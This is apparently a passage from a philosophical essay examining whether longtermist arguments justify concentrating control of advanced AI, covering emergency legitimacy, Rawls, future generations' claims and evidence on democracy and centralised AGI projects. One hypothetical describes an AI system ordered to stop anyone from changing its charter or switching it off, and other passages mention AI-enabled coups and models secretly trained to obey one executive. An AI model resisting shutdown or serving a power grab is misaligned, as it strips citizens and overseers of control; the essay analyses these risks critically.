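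Other philosophers ask how an emergency affects a government's legitimacy, or right to rule. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga 2021) distinguishes two kinds. A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways they can accept, which today usually means democratically and with respect for rights. A government can have both in normal times, but when they conflict, Mittiga puts safety first, as many governments did when they restricted movement and assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic. He offers this as a warning that people who dislike authoritarian measures should prevent the crises that only such measures could end.

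The danger from AI has been building for years, so one may doubt that it is an emergency. Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace raise this doubt about climate change, which they think leaves time to make laws. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with the example of an asteroid that will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless countries start decades of work immediately. That would be an emergency, though neither sudden nor brief. This is a good reply, but scientists in the example agree about the asteroid, whereas the danger from AI is much more disputed.

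Mittiga allows emergency powers only if no other option can meet the danger at the necessary speed or scale, the powers have a reasonable chance of ending the emergency, and they go no further than it requires. He also thinks it defensible to demand transparency and accountability, and he denies that climate action alone could make a fully authoritarian regime legitimate. A government that took emergency powers to inspect data centres and halt training runs could meet all these requirements. But if a group that nobody can check held such powers, citizens could not tell whether it was meeting them, and could do nothing if it wasn't.

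A review of Mittiga's 2024 book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions whether the two kinds of legitimacy separate so neatly. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and how much its citizens will accept is a political question. So is how much risk to accept from AI. One person may accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster for the sake of new medicines, and another may find that risk intolerable. Anyone who declares the danger too great for ordinary politics has already decided for everyone how much risk is acceptable.

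Schmidt and Barrett have a more basic objection. Many philosophers agree that a government can lose its right to rule by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain that right by doing enough good. A swimmer who rescues a stranger from a river does not gain authority over the stranger's money. The defender can answer that the controllers need only an excuse for ruling without that right. But an excuse covers only what the rescue requires, so the swimmer may tear the stranger's coat but must let go once they are ashore.

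### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

The Stakes-Sensitivity Argument depends on adding up the interests of trillions of people, which some moral views do not allow. T. M. Scanlon and others hold that a large harm to one person can matter more than any number of smaller harms to others. On such a view, we compare what each person stands to lose instead of adding the losses together.

That is bad for the accumulation argument, since no number of slightly richer descendants could outweigh one person's serious loss. It is better for the safety argument, because dying is worse than losing political influence, but the size of the future population no longer matters. If we take probabilities into account, people might reasonably give up their influence to cut their own risk of death from 20 per cent to 5. Hardly anyone would do so for a cut of one in a million, and the possibility that 10¹⁴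 other people might be born would not change that.

On person-affecting views in population ethics, which Jan Narveson defended, bringing a new happy person into existence is neither good nor bad. If so, people who are never born lose nothing, and nobody wrongs them. Extinction would still be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, and their deaths may be reason enough to act. Schmidt and Barrett cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that most measures against extinction and similar catastrophes are competitive by the ordinary cost-benefit standards of rich countries, even counting only people now alive.

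Appealing to the interests of people alive today also helps the defender answer Rawls, who wants the gain to go to the people who bear the burden. If concentrated control saves the lives of those who lose influence under it, they are at least among the beneficiaries. But the case then rests on billions of people instead of 10¹⁴, so the defender loses the numbers that were supposed to outweigh every objection.

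People who will be born raise a different puzzle, the non-identity problem. Suppose concentrated control leads to permanent tyranny, and Anna, born in 2150, lives under it. If her ancestors had kept control shared, different couples would have met, and other people would have been born instead of her. So as long as her life is worth living, she cannot complain that concentration made her worse off. Likewise, people who flourished under the controllers could not say that they would have been worse off under shared control.

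Many political philosophers reply that we can wrong people by bringing them into existence if their lives will fall below a decent minimum or others will violate their rights. On this view, Anna would have a complaint. Others think we have duties to whoever will hold a certain position, such as citizen in 2150, just as the builder of a school owes a sound roof to whichever children attend it.

Both replies protect people who will exist, but neither gives a merely possible person a claim to be born. Schmidt and Barrett ask whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came after us. The living can therefore wrong later generations by leaving them under a tyranny, but apparently not by letting humanity go extinct. This is awkward for anyone who defends risking tyranny to avoid extinction as a matter of justice to future people.

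Perhaps we have a duty to promote justice that we do not owe to anyone in particular. Rawls's natural duty to further just institutions is one such duty. But it is hard to extend to extinction. If the duty is to prevent injustice, extinction would fulfil it fully. If it is to increase the total amount of justice, we should want as many people as possible to live under just institutions, yet we don't think a large country is more just than a small one merely because more people live there.

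The original position may offer another reason to object to extinction. Mogensen argues that Rawls's formal rules don't clearly exclude Gustafsson's principle of consuming everything and leaving no descendants. The principle gives the parties no information that would distinguish them from other people who exist, and one can state it without naming any generation. But if the parties would rather learn that many generations exist, as Mogensen suggests, a Rawlsian can object to extinction without relying on the claims of people who may never be born. The parties still would not know from this how much liberty to give up to make extinction less likely.

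The simplest answer may be that the end of humanity could be a catastrophe without being an injustice to those who are never born. On Scanlon's view, justice concerns what we owe to one another, and morality includes more than that. But a defender of concentrated control who accepts this answer cannot use the size of the future to show that such control is just, only that it is, at most, an injustice worth committing.

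### Permanent tyranny as one of the stakes

Even if we accept the Stakes-Sensitivity Argument in full, it does not favour concentrated control as such. It makes consequences decisive, and one possible consequence of concentrated control is a tyranny that lasts as long as the future the argument is meant to protect. Everyone whom longtermists count as saved from extinction would then live under that tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Schmidt and Barrett cite, argues that AI surveillance and longer lifespans might let dictators hold power for a very long time.

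Uncertainty about which values are right is a further reason for caution, because it makes it dangerous to let anybody fix them for good. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that longtermists may have reason to treat freedom as the default. Free societies are less likely to lock in a mistake and are probably better at discovering one. Schmidt and Barrett also think that longtermists should be alarmed by a government that in effect declared a permanent emergency.

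A longtermist may still prefer tyranny to extinction, and the invented figures in the table show how much depends on the strength of that preference. In these figures, a future with just institutions is worth 100. If life under permanent tyranny is worth 0, loosely shared control scores 76 and concentrated control 71. The two score the same if it is worth about 24. If it is worth 50, concentrated control scores 83 and loosely shared control 78. Strict limits on everyone, if they work as assumed, score higher than concentrated control unless life under tyranny is worth more than about 84.

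## Whether the claims of the unborn can override the living electorate

Strict limits on AI need a legislature willing to pass them, and voters may refuse to support them. The limits would delay medicines and slow growth for current voters, while much of the benefit would go to people not yet born. A defender of concentrated control can then argue that the voters are risking other people's lives and that somebody should overrule them.

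### What Rawls allows when a majority is wrong

Rawls discusses this problem in §45 of *A Theory of Justice*, and both sides can quote him. He spends most of the section arguing against pure time preference. He agrees with the philosopher Henry Sidgwick that it is irrational in an individual, and he considers it unjust in a society. At a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year, one death today would count for as much as nineteen deaths a century from now. Rawls does let a society discount future benefits for uncertainty and use an interest rate to choose among investments.

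Voters do discount the future, however. Schmidt and Barrett note that the economist Stephen Marglin appealed to democracy in 1963 to defend discounting by governments. Rawls replies that who should decide is a separate question from whether they have decided justly. Once the electorate has clearly expressed its will in law, he writes, a government "cannot override it without ceasing to be democratic", and it has no authority to nullify the voters' view of how much to save. But in this passage he gives voters the final say only because they are more likely to be right than a government that could overrule them. They can still be wrong, as a jury can convict an innocent person after a fair trial, and they may even do irreversible damage that another form of government might have prevented. Rawls finds "nothing sacrosanct" about a public decision on saving, and he thinks it is more open to question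 because the people it injures are absent.

Rawls therefore holds that a democrat may commit civil disobedience or refuse on grounds of conscience to comply, and that a democratic government official may even try to circumvent the public will. In his view, these people remain democrats unless they think some other form of government would be better and work to bring it about.

Suppose a legislature abolishes all safety testing of AI because the tests are expensive. Engineers could refuse to release untested systems. Protesters could block the road to a data centre and accept arrest. An official could use what discretion she has over her budget to keep a testing laboratory open. The voters could still respond by having the protesters prosecuted, having the official dismissed or changing their minds about the law. If the official instead gave the laboratory's director permanent control of every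 advanced AI system in the country, the voters could do nothing about it.

Rawls does not say how far an official may go, and an official who evaded every law she thought unfair to the future would in effect be governing alone. But he is discussing particular laws that are seriously unjust, and he presents resistance as a way to correct democratic policies. A reasonable limit would allow an official to obstruct a decision but not to take away the voters' power to make the next one. That would also rule out most secret evasion, since voters cannot respond to what they don't know about.

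An advocate of concentrated control could appeal to Rawls's definition of a democrat as someone who believes that a democratic constitution is the one most likely to produce just and effective laws. If a small group with advanced AI would produce better laws, that seems to be a reason to stop being a democrat.

Rawls's standard of justice includes equal political liberty, so a constitution that leaves most people without effective influence is unjust in an important respect, however good its laws are. He also expects that a government that can override voters on saving would normally cause more injustice than it prevented. "Normally" leaves room for exceptions, but anyone who claims one has to show that it is one.

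### Whether future people are entitled to a vote

The defender can also question whether the living electorate is the right electorate. Democratic theorists call the question of who should be included the boundary problem. A vote cannot settle it, because we would first have to know who may vote. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, while under the all-subjected principle, everyone it binds or coerces should. A power plant near a border affects people in the neighbouring country, but they are not subject to the laws of the country that built it.

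Both principles seem at first to include future people, who outnumber the living by about 10,000 to one even on the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. If so, today's elections look like rule by a tiny minority.

Torbjörn Tännsjö resists this conclusion in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*. He argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. The non-identity problem supports his argument, since our policies affect who will be born. But few people will believe that burying leaky nuclear waste affects nobody in 2300, and those who think we have duties to whoever will be a citizen then can reject his conclusion.

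A more practical difficulty is that future people could not cast their own votes. Living proxies would have to vote for them, and those proxies would outvote the rest of humanity 10,000 to one. The all-affected principle is supposed to spread power among everyone with something at stake, but applied this way it would give nearly all power to the proxies.

The philosopher Tyler John puts the claim in terms of legitimacy instead of votes. A state needs a right to rule because it stands in some relation to the people it rules, such as coercing or dominating them. John argues that this relation, whichever it is, also holds between a state and later generations. He concludes in *Chronopolitanism* (2022) that the most promising theories of legitimacy give states duties to future generations as well as to present citizens.

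If John is right, a state has to justify itself to more people than we thought, but the words "as well as" imply that it keeps its duties to the living. A state that took effective political power from its citizens for the sake of the unborn would lose its legitimacy among the living. It would not gain legitimacy among the unborn by that act alone, because they would not have chosen the controllers either. John himself proposes institutions that hold governments accountable in retrospect, not ones that remove accountability.

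### Whether the living can rule people who are not yet born

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that we do not rule future people, just as the Romans do not rule us. "Only the future can enforce the law on the future," he writes. People in 2150 can repeal our laws, and if they keep them, presumably they want to.

Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, tests this claim by comparing later periods with foreign countries. France can punish a French citizen for a crime committed abroad, because the offender may return to France or own a house there that the state can seize. A generation cannot enforce its rules on later ones in this way. Suppose Armenian law today required a special commemoration of the Armenian genocide in 2115, and Armenians abolished the requirement in 2114. Nobody from our time could punish them. Gosseries concludes that we leave rules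 to later people but do not, in the ordinary sense, rule them.

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) think the dead can rule through intermediaries. A line manager who enforces head office's rules subjects the staff to head office, even if nobody from head office ever visits. In the same way, American judges who enforce a constitution drafted in 1787 subject living citizens, in part, to the people who drafted it. On this view, the subjection holds even though the judges could all refuse, since the line managers could all refuse too. People may also keep an old law without wanting it, because changing a constitution is difficult and a large majority may dislike a provision for decades without managing to remove it. Magaña and González-Ricoy think the subjection is stronger where a constitution is hard to amend and weaker where judges adapt it to new circumstances.

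Still, these intermediaries are alive, and their contemporaries can persuade or replace them. Advanced AI could remove that possibility. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely, and how a regime could use the same developments to gain power and then entrench its values. A global government without competitors might preserve its constitution for an extremely long time. People might also learn to shape the preferences of later generations, who would then not want to repeal what they had inherited.

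In a hypothetical case, a small group puts an AI system in charge of a country's courts, police and power supply in 2035. The group gives it a fixed charter and instructs it to stop anyone who tries to change the charter or switch the system off. By 2135 the whole group is dead and every citizen wants a new charter, but the system prevents them from adopting one. No living person enforces the old charter, so Beckman's claim that only the future can enforce the law on the future is false in this case. Magaña and González-Ricoy recall that Gosseries considered "intelligent time bombs", devices that would react to events after their makers had died, and set the idea aside as "too far-fetched", but such devices are more plausible now.

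Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, offers a possible answer. He argues that imposing burdens on people is not the same as governing them. Governing requires de facto authority, which means roughly that people generally obey, and he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over another. A collapsed bridge limits where people can go but has no authority over them, and an AI system that only closed off some options might be similar. But a system that gave orders, which people obeyed to avoid punishment, would look like an authority by any ordinary test. This imagined case doesn't show that such a system is likely, but it does show that Beckman's reply depends on technology as well as on the nature of law.

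Gosseries also doubts that the difference between ruling people and merely affecting them should matter so much. Destroying an island, for example, keeps people off it more surely than a law against landing there. It would be strange if we needed future people's agreement to regulate the colour of their ice cream but not to decide whether humanity survives. He thinks we should include future people in decisions with effects that large if we could. Since we cannot, he relies instead on democratic legitimacy among the living and on duties of justice and morality towards those who come later.

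Lock-in can therefore defeat Beckman's reply, but this doesn't help the case for concentrated control. The complaint that we rule later people without their consent is strong only if they cannot undo what the controllers have done, and then it is a complaint against the controllers. The surest way to avoid ruling the unborn is to leave them laws and AI systems that they can change. A defender might answer that a worse group will lock in its own values unless a better one takes control first. This argument appeals to an emergency, so it must meet the conditions for emergency powers.

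### Institutions that voters cannot abolish

A democracy might protect future people, without giving anyone complete control, by setting up institutions that present voters cannot easily undo. In an essay directed at Schmidt and Barrett, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions strong enough to do this would no longer be democratic. In what they call the Substitution Test, they take four features of democracy, replace each with what they think longtermism requires, and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

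| Feature of democracy | Longtermist replacement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must regularly have their power renewed | Permanent institutions | A council for future generations whose members might serve for life |
| Later majorities can reverse a decision | Entrenched decisions | AI safety rules that only a 90 per cent majority can change |
| Officials answer to the people who live alongside them | Officials serve future people and are shielded from present voters | A board that can override a majority on behalf of later generations |
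| The future remains open to political dispute | Experts fix the course | Permanent goals built into advanced AI |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare this to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but if we also replace the wheels, steering and frame, at some point we have built something else. Under the 90 per cent rule, 11 per cent of citizens in 2075 could hold the other 89 per cent to a decision made before many of them were born. Such a country might still hold elections and be governed well. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that the exchange could be worth making to ensure humanity's survival, but they want its supporters to admit that they are giving up democracy.

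The weak point is the claim that longtermism requires permanence and irreversibility. A reader who commented on the essay objected that a longtermist might want these but does not need them. A law that a simple majority can repeal may still do a great deal of good while it lasts. The reader added that later people will probably know better than we do how to improve the long term, which is a reason to leave decisions to them.

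Schmidt and Barrett define institutional longtermism modestly, as the view that we should often give significant weight to long-term effects when we evaluate institutions. A parliament could do that by requiring a published forecast before it votes. Schmidt and Barrett also describe a "patient" version of the view, which tries to make institutions better at experimenting and learning. An institution has to be able to reverse its mistakes if it is to learn, so on this version longtermists should want to keep reversibility, one of the features that Gregory and Maheshwari think longtermists must replace.

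Gregory and Maheshwari fairly answer that weak institutions may not last. A programme to prepare for pandemics decades away is tempting to cut in a recession. Reversible protection is therefore unreliable, and longtermists may have to accept some unreliability to keep democracy. However, the Substitution Test succeeds against concentrated control, because a group that nobody can effectively check replaces all four features at once.

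### Who may speak for people who cannot speak

Democracies already entrench some rules, including those that protect free elections, so entrenchment can't always be undemocratic. In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) offers a way to tell when it is. He accepts that democracies neglect later people, a bias he calls presentism. He considers it partly a virtue, because democracies are less willing than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant utopia. But the neglect is serious, and he proposes that the living act as trustees of the democratic process for those who come later.

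These trustees would not try to promote every interest of future people, since nobody can know what people in 2300 will want. Thompson argues that the less we know about what later people will need, the more important it is that they can govern themselves and decide it together.

The less demanding version of his principle adapts Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave "enough and as good" for others. Each generation should leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. The more demanding version requires a generation to increase that capacity as far as it can without reducing its own. In both versions, the living may bind later majorities only where this helps those majorities reach settled and informed judgments. They may therefore entrench the right to vote, but not an energy policy or the rule of a particular group. The living would have failed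 as trustees if concentrated control left later people rich but unable to govern themselves.

Rawls's parties reason fairly from the standpoint of every generation only because they don't know which generation is theirs. A real trustee knows that she is alive in 2026, what she owns, who her rivals are, and that she will die before most of the results of her decisions are known. Even if she is conscientious, she cannot forget these facts. An advocate of concentrated control may claim that she would reason as the parties do, but nothing in the original position shows that. A party who doesn't know who she is also couldn't propose that she herself should be in charge.

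Real trustees do not decide behind a veil of ignorance, so theorists have tried to design their offices carefully. Thompson discusses two proposals to reserve seats in the legislature for representatives of the future. In one, members of groups committed to environmental sustainability would elect these representatives. Those members would then have two votes each while everyone else had one. Environmental groups also do not represent all the interests of future people. In the other proposal, every citizen would have an extra vote for the special representatives, who could delay legislation. The state would then have to decide which parties truly cared about the future. Thompson thinks both proposals fail because they imitate ordinary representation, which needs constituents who exist.

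He prefers a body outside the legislature, modeled partly on the Tribune of the Plebs in the Roman Republic. Tribunes served fixed terms, and at the height of their power they could veto laws and force the legislature to consider their proposals. A modern version might be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens, who would at least resemble the people they represented.

Beckman argues that representatives can sometimes be legitimate without authorisation from those they represent, so such a body may have a claim to legitimacy even though future people can't appoint it. But a tribune who delays a bill leaves the legislature in place, whereas controllers without effective checks would make the decision themselves. Thompson warns that trustees in any office of this kind may have too little power to help anyone, or may use their power for their own purposes. He considers weakness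 the more likely failure in present democracies. With concentrated control of AI, abuse is more likely because the trustees would begin with more power than anyone else.

### Appeals to the future that serve present power

Some critics think this abuse has already begun. In her talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) calls longtermism the main ideology AI companies use to present their work as philanthropy. She argues that the promise of enormous benefits to future people makes building AGI seem more important than the harm the companies do now, such as exploiting workers, spreading false news and using huge amounts of energy. She points out that technology billionaires have funded institutes that study extinction risk, and that Elon Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy".

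Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach made a similar charge in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They ask us to imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might destroy humanity later. The billionaire can pay for research on the distant danger to persuade the public that someone is dealing with the "really big" threat, and so avoid regulation of the harm people already suffer. Kaspersen and Wallach accept that MacAskill and other philosophers mean well, but they worry that powerful people can use a sincere argument for their own ends.

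The best reply is that an argument can be useful to rich people and still be sound. Public health research would not become false if a drug company paid for it, although we would check it more carefully. The charge also fits some longtermists badly. Crary herself mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants the United States to halt AI research, a position that does little to shield AI companies from criticism. She also treats longtermism as a theory that adds up well-being and lets a large enough sum excuse mass suffering. Some arguments for longtermism do have that form, but Schmidt and Barrett's argument requires only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can limit.

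People without power also appeal to the future. *The Future as a Democratic Resource* (2025) argues that visions of a future world support democratic politics by helping people view the present critically, form a group that can act together, and stay committed when things go badly. Campaigners for women's suffrage, many of whom died before they could vote, had good reason to talk about later generations. But they wanted more people to share in power, and they had to persuade those who disagreed.

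The critics' charge therefore gives us a reason to distrust people who invoke longtermism to gain power, though it doesn't refute longtermism itself. Pensioners can contradict a politician who misrepresents what they want, and vote for someone else, but nobody born in 2200 can contradict a chief executive who claims to act for them. If the person making such a claim would gain power from it, living people have to check it, and they can do that only if they keep the power to refuse.

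## Whether concentrated control does benefit later generations

Every version of the case for concentrated control of AI depends on whether the promised benefit to later generations is likely to arrive. Living people need to judge this to check a claim to be acting for the unborn. No society has tried such control, so the evidence is indirect. Economists have compared democracies with other governments, and people who study AI have tried to work out how one powerful project would differ from several.

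### Democracy and growth

The accumulation argument would be stronger if countries grew faster when fewer people held power. Many economists used to think they did, or at least that democracy made no difference to growth. John Gerring and colleagues reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that democracy's effect on growth over the previous fifty years had been negative or null.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite. The study covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counts 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. A country that became democratic had about 20 per cent more output per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have had, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

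Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because economies tend to slump just before a country becomes democratic. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 90, the dictator flees, and output climbs back to 100. Anyone who measures growth from the year the dictator fled will credit democracy with an 11 per cent gain that was only a recovery.

Acemoglu and colleagues try to remove this error with three methods. The first predicts each country's output from its output in earlier years and from its permanent features, such as its history. The second compares countries that became democratic with dictatorships whose output had recently changed in similar ways. Because democracy spreads in regional waves, the third uses only the part of a country's political change that can be predicted from changes in its region. The main estimates are all between about 20 and 25 per cent.

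Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can fully test. The comparisons based on past output are valid only if countries that became democratic weren't already heading for better growth. The method based on regional waves is valid only if a wave affects growth through democracy alone, but the wave that followed the fall of communism also opened countries to trade and foreign investment. Acemoglu and colleagues try to separate out such shocks, and it's reassuring that methods with different weaknesses agree. But other economists have used similar data and found no significant effect, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to a failure to allow for the slump.

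The result also concerns an average country. They point out that a move to democracy would only bring North Korea's politics closer to the average among electoral democracies, which include Bangladesh and Nepal, rather than turn the country into South Korea.

Their evidence on why democracies grow is weaker, but it suggests that democracies invest more, provide better schooling and health care, and suffer less unrest. The finding about investment is a problem for the accumulation argument, which implies that investment should be higher when fewer people are in charge. It counts against taking away political power to speed up growth, though it doesn't refute the premise that rich owners save more than other people, because a democracy can have very unequal wealth.

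### Growth under authoritarian governments

China is the strongest counterexample. Its output per person grew more than tenfold between 1980 and 2010 under a single party, far more than a gain of 20 per cent. Hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty. China has also saved more than 40 per cent of its output in most years of this century, about twice the share typical of rich democracies. South Korea and Taiwan also industrialised under authoritarian governments. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the columnist Tom Friedman, who wrote in 2009 that a reasonably enlightened single party can impose difficult but necessary policies.

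Some of the people who were made to sacrifice for this kind of growth got nothing in return. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's government seized grain from peasants to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, and the famine of 1932–33 killed millions. In China, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation, in 1958, and the resulting famine killed tens of millions. The Soviet planned economy eventually stagnated and collapsed, so the sacrifice did not secure lasting wealth for later generations either.

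The later East Asian booms are a better precedent. Many South Korean workers who put up with low pay and the suppression of independent unions in the 1960s later saw their own incomes rise several times over. Much of the economic gain therefore reached the people who had borne the burden. However, they could not choose their president freely until 1987, and it took mass protests to win that right.

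It is also hard to say how much of China's growth came from concentrated power. The boom began after 1978, when the government gave up some control over the economy and let farming families sell some of what they grew. The same party had presided over the famine twenty years earlier, and voters could not remove it either time. A ruling group without effective checks can evidently do very well or very badly, and an advocate of concentrated control has to explain how anyone would know in advance which to expect.

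### How governments treat people not yet born

A government could also serve later people by giving up some growth to protect the climate or educate children. Many people are frustrated that democracies do too little of this. In 2010 the scientist James Lovelock suggested that it might be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while to deal with the environmental emergency.

The philosopher Roman Krznaric tested the idea in openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*. He used an index from McQuilkin's *Doing Justice to the Future* that tries to measure how much a country invests or sacrifices for the well-being of later generations. Krznaric and McQuilkin compared the 2019 scores of 122 countries, on a scale from 1 to 100, with a separate measure of liberal democracy.

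| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 60 | 62 |
| Average score | 60 | 42 |
| Share scoring above the midpoint | 75% | 37% |
| Number among the 25 highest scores | 21 | 4 |
| Number among the 25 lowest scores | 4 | 21 |

The gap is large, but how much it means depends on what goes into the score. According to the Intergenerational Solidarity Index's *About the Index*, the score combines nine statistics in three areas. The environmental ones are forest cover, carbon footprint and low-carbon energy. The economic ones are wealth inequality, the balance of payments with other countries, and net savings. The social ones are class sizes in primary schools, child deaths compared with what a country's income would predict, and the birth rate. The formula makes it hard for a country to offset failure in one area with success in another, so area scores of 90, 90 and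 10 give a total of 43 rather than their ordinary average of 63. Countries that produce a lot of fossil fuel then lose points.

Several of these choices could produce a correlation with democracy even if democracy had no effect on care for the future. Rich countries can afford small classes, and rich countries are more often democratic. The deduction for fossil fuels lowers the scores of the Gulf monarchies, whose oil may also help to explain their form of government. Treating unequal wealth as a failure towards later generations is a moral judgment that some people would reject. A society that had secured just institutions and stopped adding to its capital would get the lowest possible mark for net savings, although Rawls would require it only to maintain what it had for its successors.

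The rankings of individual countries also offer little support to people who want a Western democracy in charge of AI. China ranks 25th and Singapore 41st, ahead of the United Kingdom at 45th and the United States at 62nd.

Krznaric blames China's rank largely on its carbon footprint and fossil fuel use. The energy figures date from around 2016, and China has since built solar and wind power faster than any other country, so it might rank higher now. Other authoritarian governments have been disastrous for the environment. Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up, destroying the fishing industry that depended on it. Individual cases point both ways, but the averages favour democracy, so a defender of stewardship needs evidence that concentrated control serves later generations better.

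### Why the past is an uncertain guide

The evidence on growth comes from economies that needed workers. If democracies grow faster partly because they educate people and keep them healthy, the advantage could shrink once machines do most of the work. The same change could make authoritarian rule harsher than it was in South Korea, where the government needed millions of skilled people and could not ignore them.

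Past rulers also needed people to carry out their orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that this was true even of dictators, but that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. The historical record may therefore make unaccountable rule look better than it would be with such a workforce, because past rulers' soldiers could refuse to fire.

None of this evidence tests the safety argument. The studies cover countries that survived, and a difference of 20 per cent in income would matter little if one arrangement were much more likely than another to end in extinction. To assess the safety argument, we have to look at what people expect a single AI project to do.

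### One Western project or several

In December 2024, Forethought published a comparison about centralising AGI development in the West, and revised it the following March. Centralising would remove the check that rival developers provide, though it would not by itself remove every check.

Forethought doubts that ending the race between Western companies would help much, because regulation could restrain separate companies too, and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition also helps safety in some ways. Rivals have a reason to examine one another's systems, and a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than the others.

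The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its computing power would stretch the lead to a year. It could then pause longer before taking the most dangerous step. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and the lead might shrink back to six months or less. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

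A single project would be easier to guard in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and government agencies would help protect it. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. If it employed more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have, thieves would have more ways in. Forethought therefore thinks centralising would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China.

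The clearest effect of concentrated control is that it makes abuse of power more likely. With several projects, experts at one company might notice that another had trained its AI to secretly obey its chief executive, and they would have a strong incentive to report it. With one project, few outsiders would understand the technology well enough to notice. A monopoly would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, which would leave everyone else weaker, and it would probably work more closely with the president. A government could write checks into the project's rules, but a later government could remove those checks more easily than it could remove competitors.

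Forethought's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It expects the choice between centralising and not centralising to matter less than how well either is run.

One reason for the guess is that the researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 40 per cent and thinks a single project would reduce it substantially could accept the rest of the analysis and still favour centralising. The conclusion would also change if only a single project could keep its weights safe, or if regulating several companies turned out to be hopeless.

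The note also answers the claim that control will end up in a few hands whatever anyone does. High costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and brings in $300 billion, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit. To stop the leader from widening its lead, a government could require it to offer cheap access to nearly its best models, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

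In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in relevant abilities. But she thinks the situation would become extremely precarious if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because the leading company could then gain unprecedented power.

### The chance that a few people end up in control

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a forecast that appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

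The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Someone who put the chance of both at 70 per cent would get an overall figure of about 16 per cent from these routes. The figure also rests entirely on the author's judgment. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges. The model helps keep the estimates consistent with one another, but they could still all be inaccurate.

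Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company leader alone add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could foresee the danger and has the means to stop it.

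Both supporters and opponents of a strong national project can use this forecast. Supporters will point to the autocracy that might overtake the democracies. But a national project would also put the head of government and the leading developers in the same organisation, weakening the independence that makes the company route unlikely. It could reduce one of the two largest risks and increase the other, and the forecast gives no reason to think the reduction would be greater.

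It also doesn't show how the 25 would behave. They might be generous, and later generations might flourish under them. To judge whether relying on them is a good bet, we need to compare it with what markets and elections would achieve.

### The case for markets and elections

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets under democratic government are the best system for the far future, including one with advanced AI and settlements in space. They think longtermists have repeated a mistake Karl Marx made. Marx saw capital accumulating in a few hands and predicted a crisis, but he did not foresee that democracies would respond by building welfare states.

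Part of their case is that a leader's spending depends on how many people's support he needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend and needs the support of 1,000 officers. He can give each of them $1 million, and they will want little else. If he needs the support of 10 million voters, he can give each only $100, and will do better to spend the money on roads, schools or research that all of them can use. People not yet born have no votes, but they can inherit a road or a vaccine, while most of them will get little use from the villas the officers buy with their share.

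Elections also make promises more credible. Elites who fear a revolt may offer to share their wealth, but everyone can see that they will have less reason to do so once the danger has passed. Giving the poor a vote lets them enforce the promise. By the same reasoning, a promise from unaccountable controllers to people who will live in 2200 is very weak, since those people can neither vote nor revolt when the controllers decide whether to keep it.

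The argument most relevant to concentrated control is that democracies can correct their errors. Voters who notice that things are going badly can vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib accept that better forecasting may weaken the older argument that large electorates make good judgments, but they expect error correction to matter more in the far future, because the range of possible mistakes will be wider.

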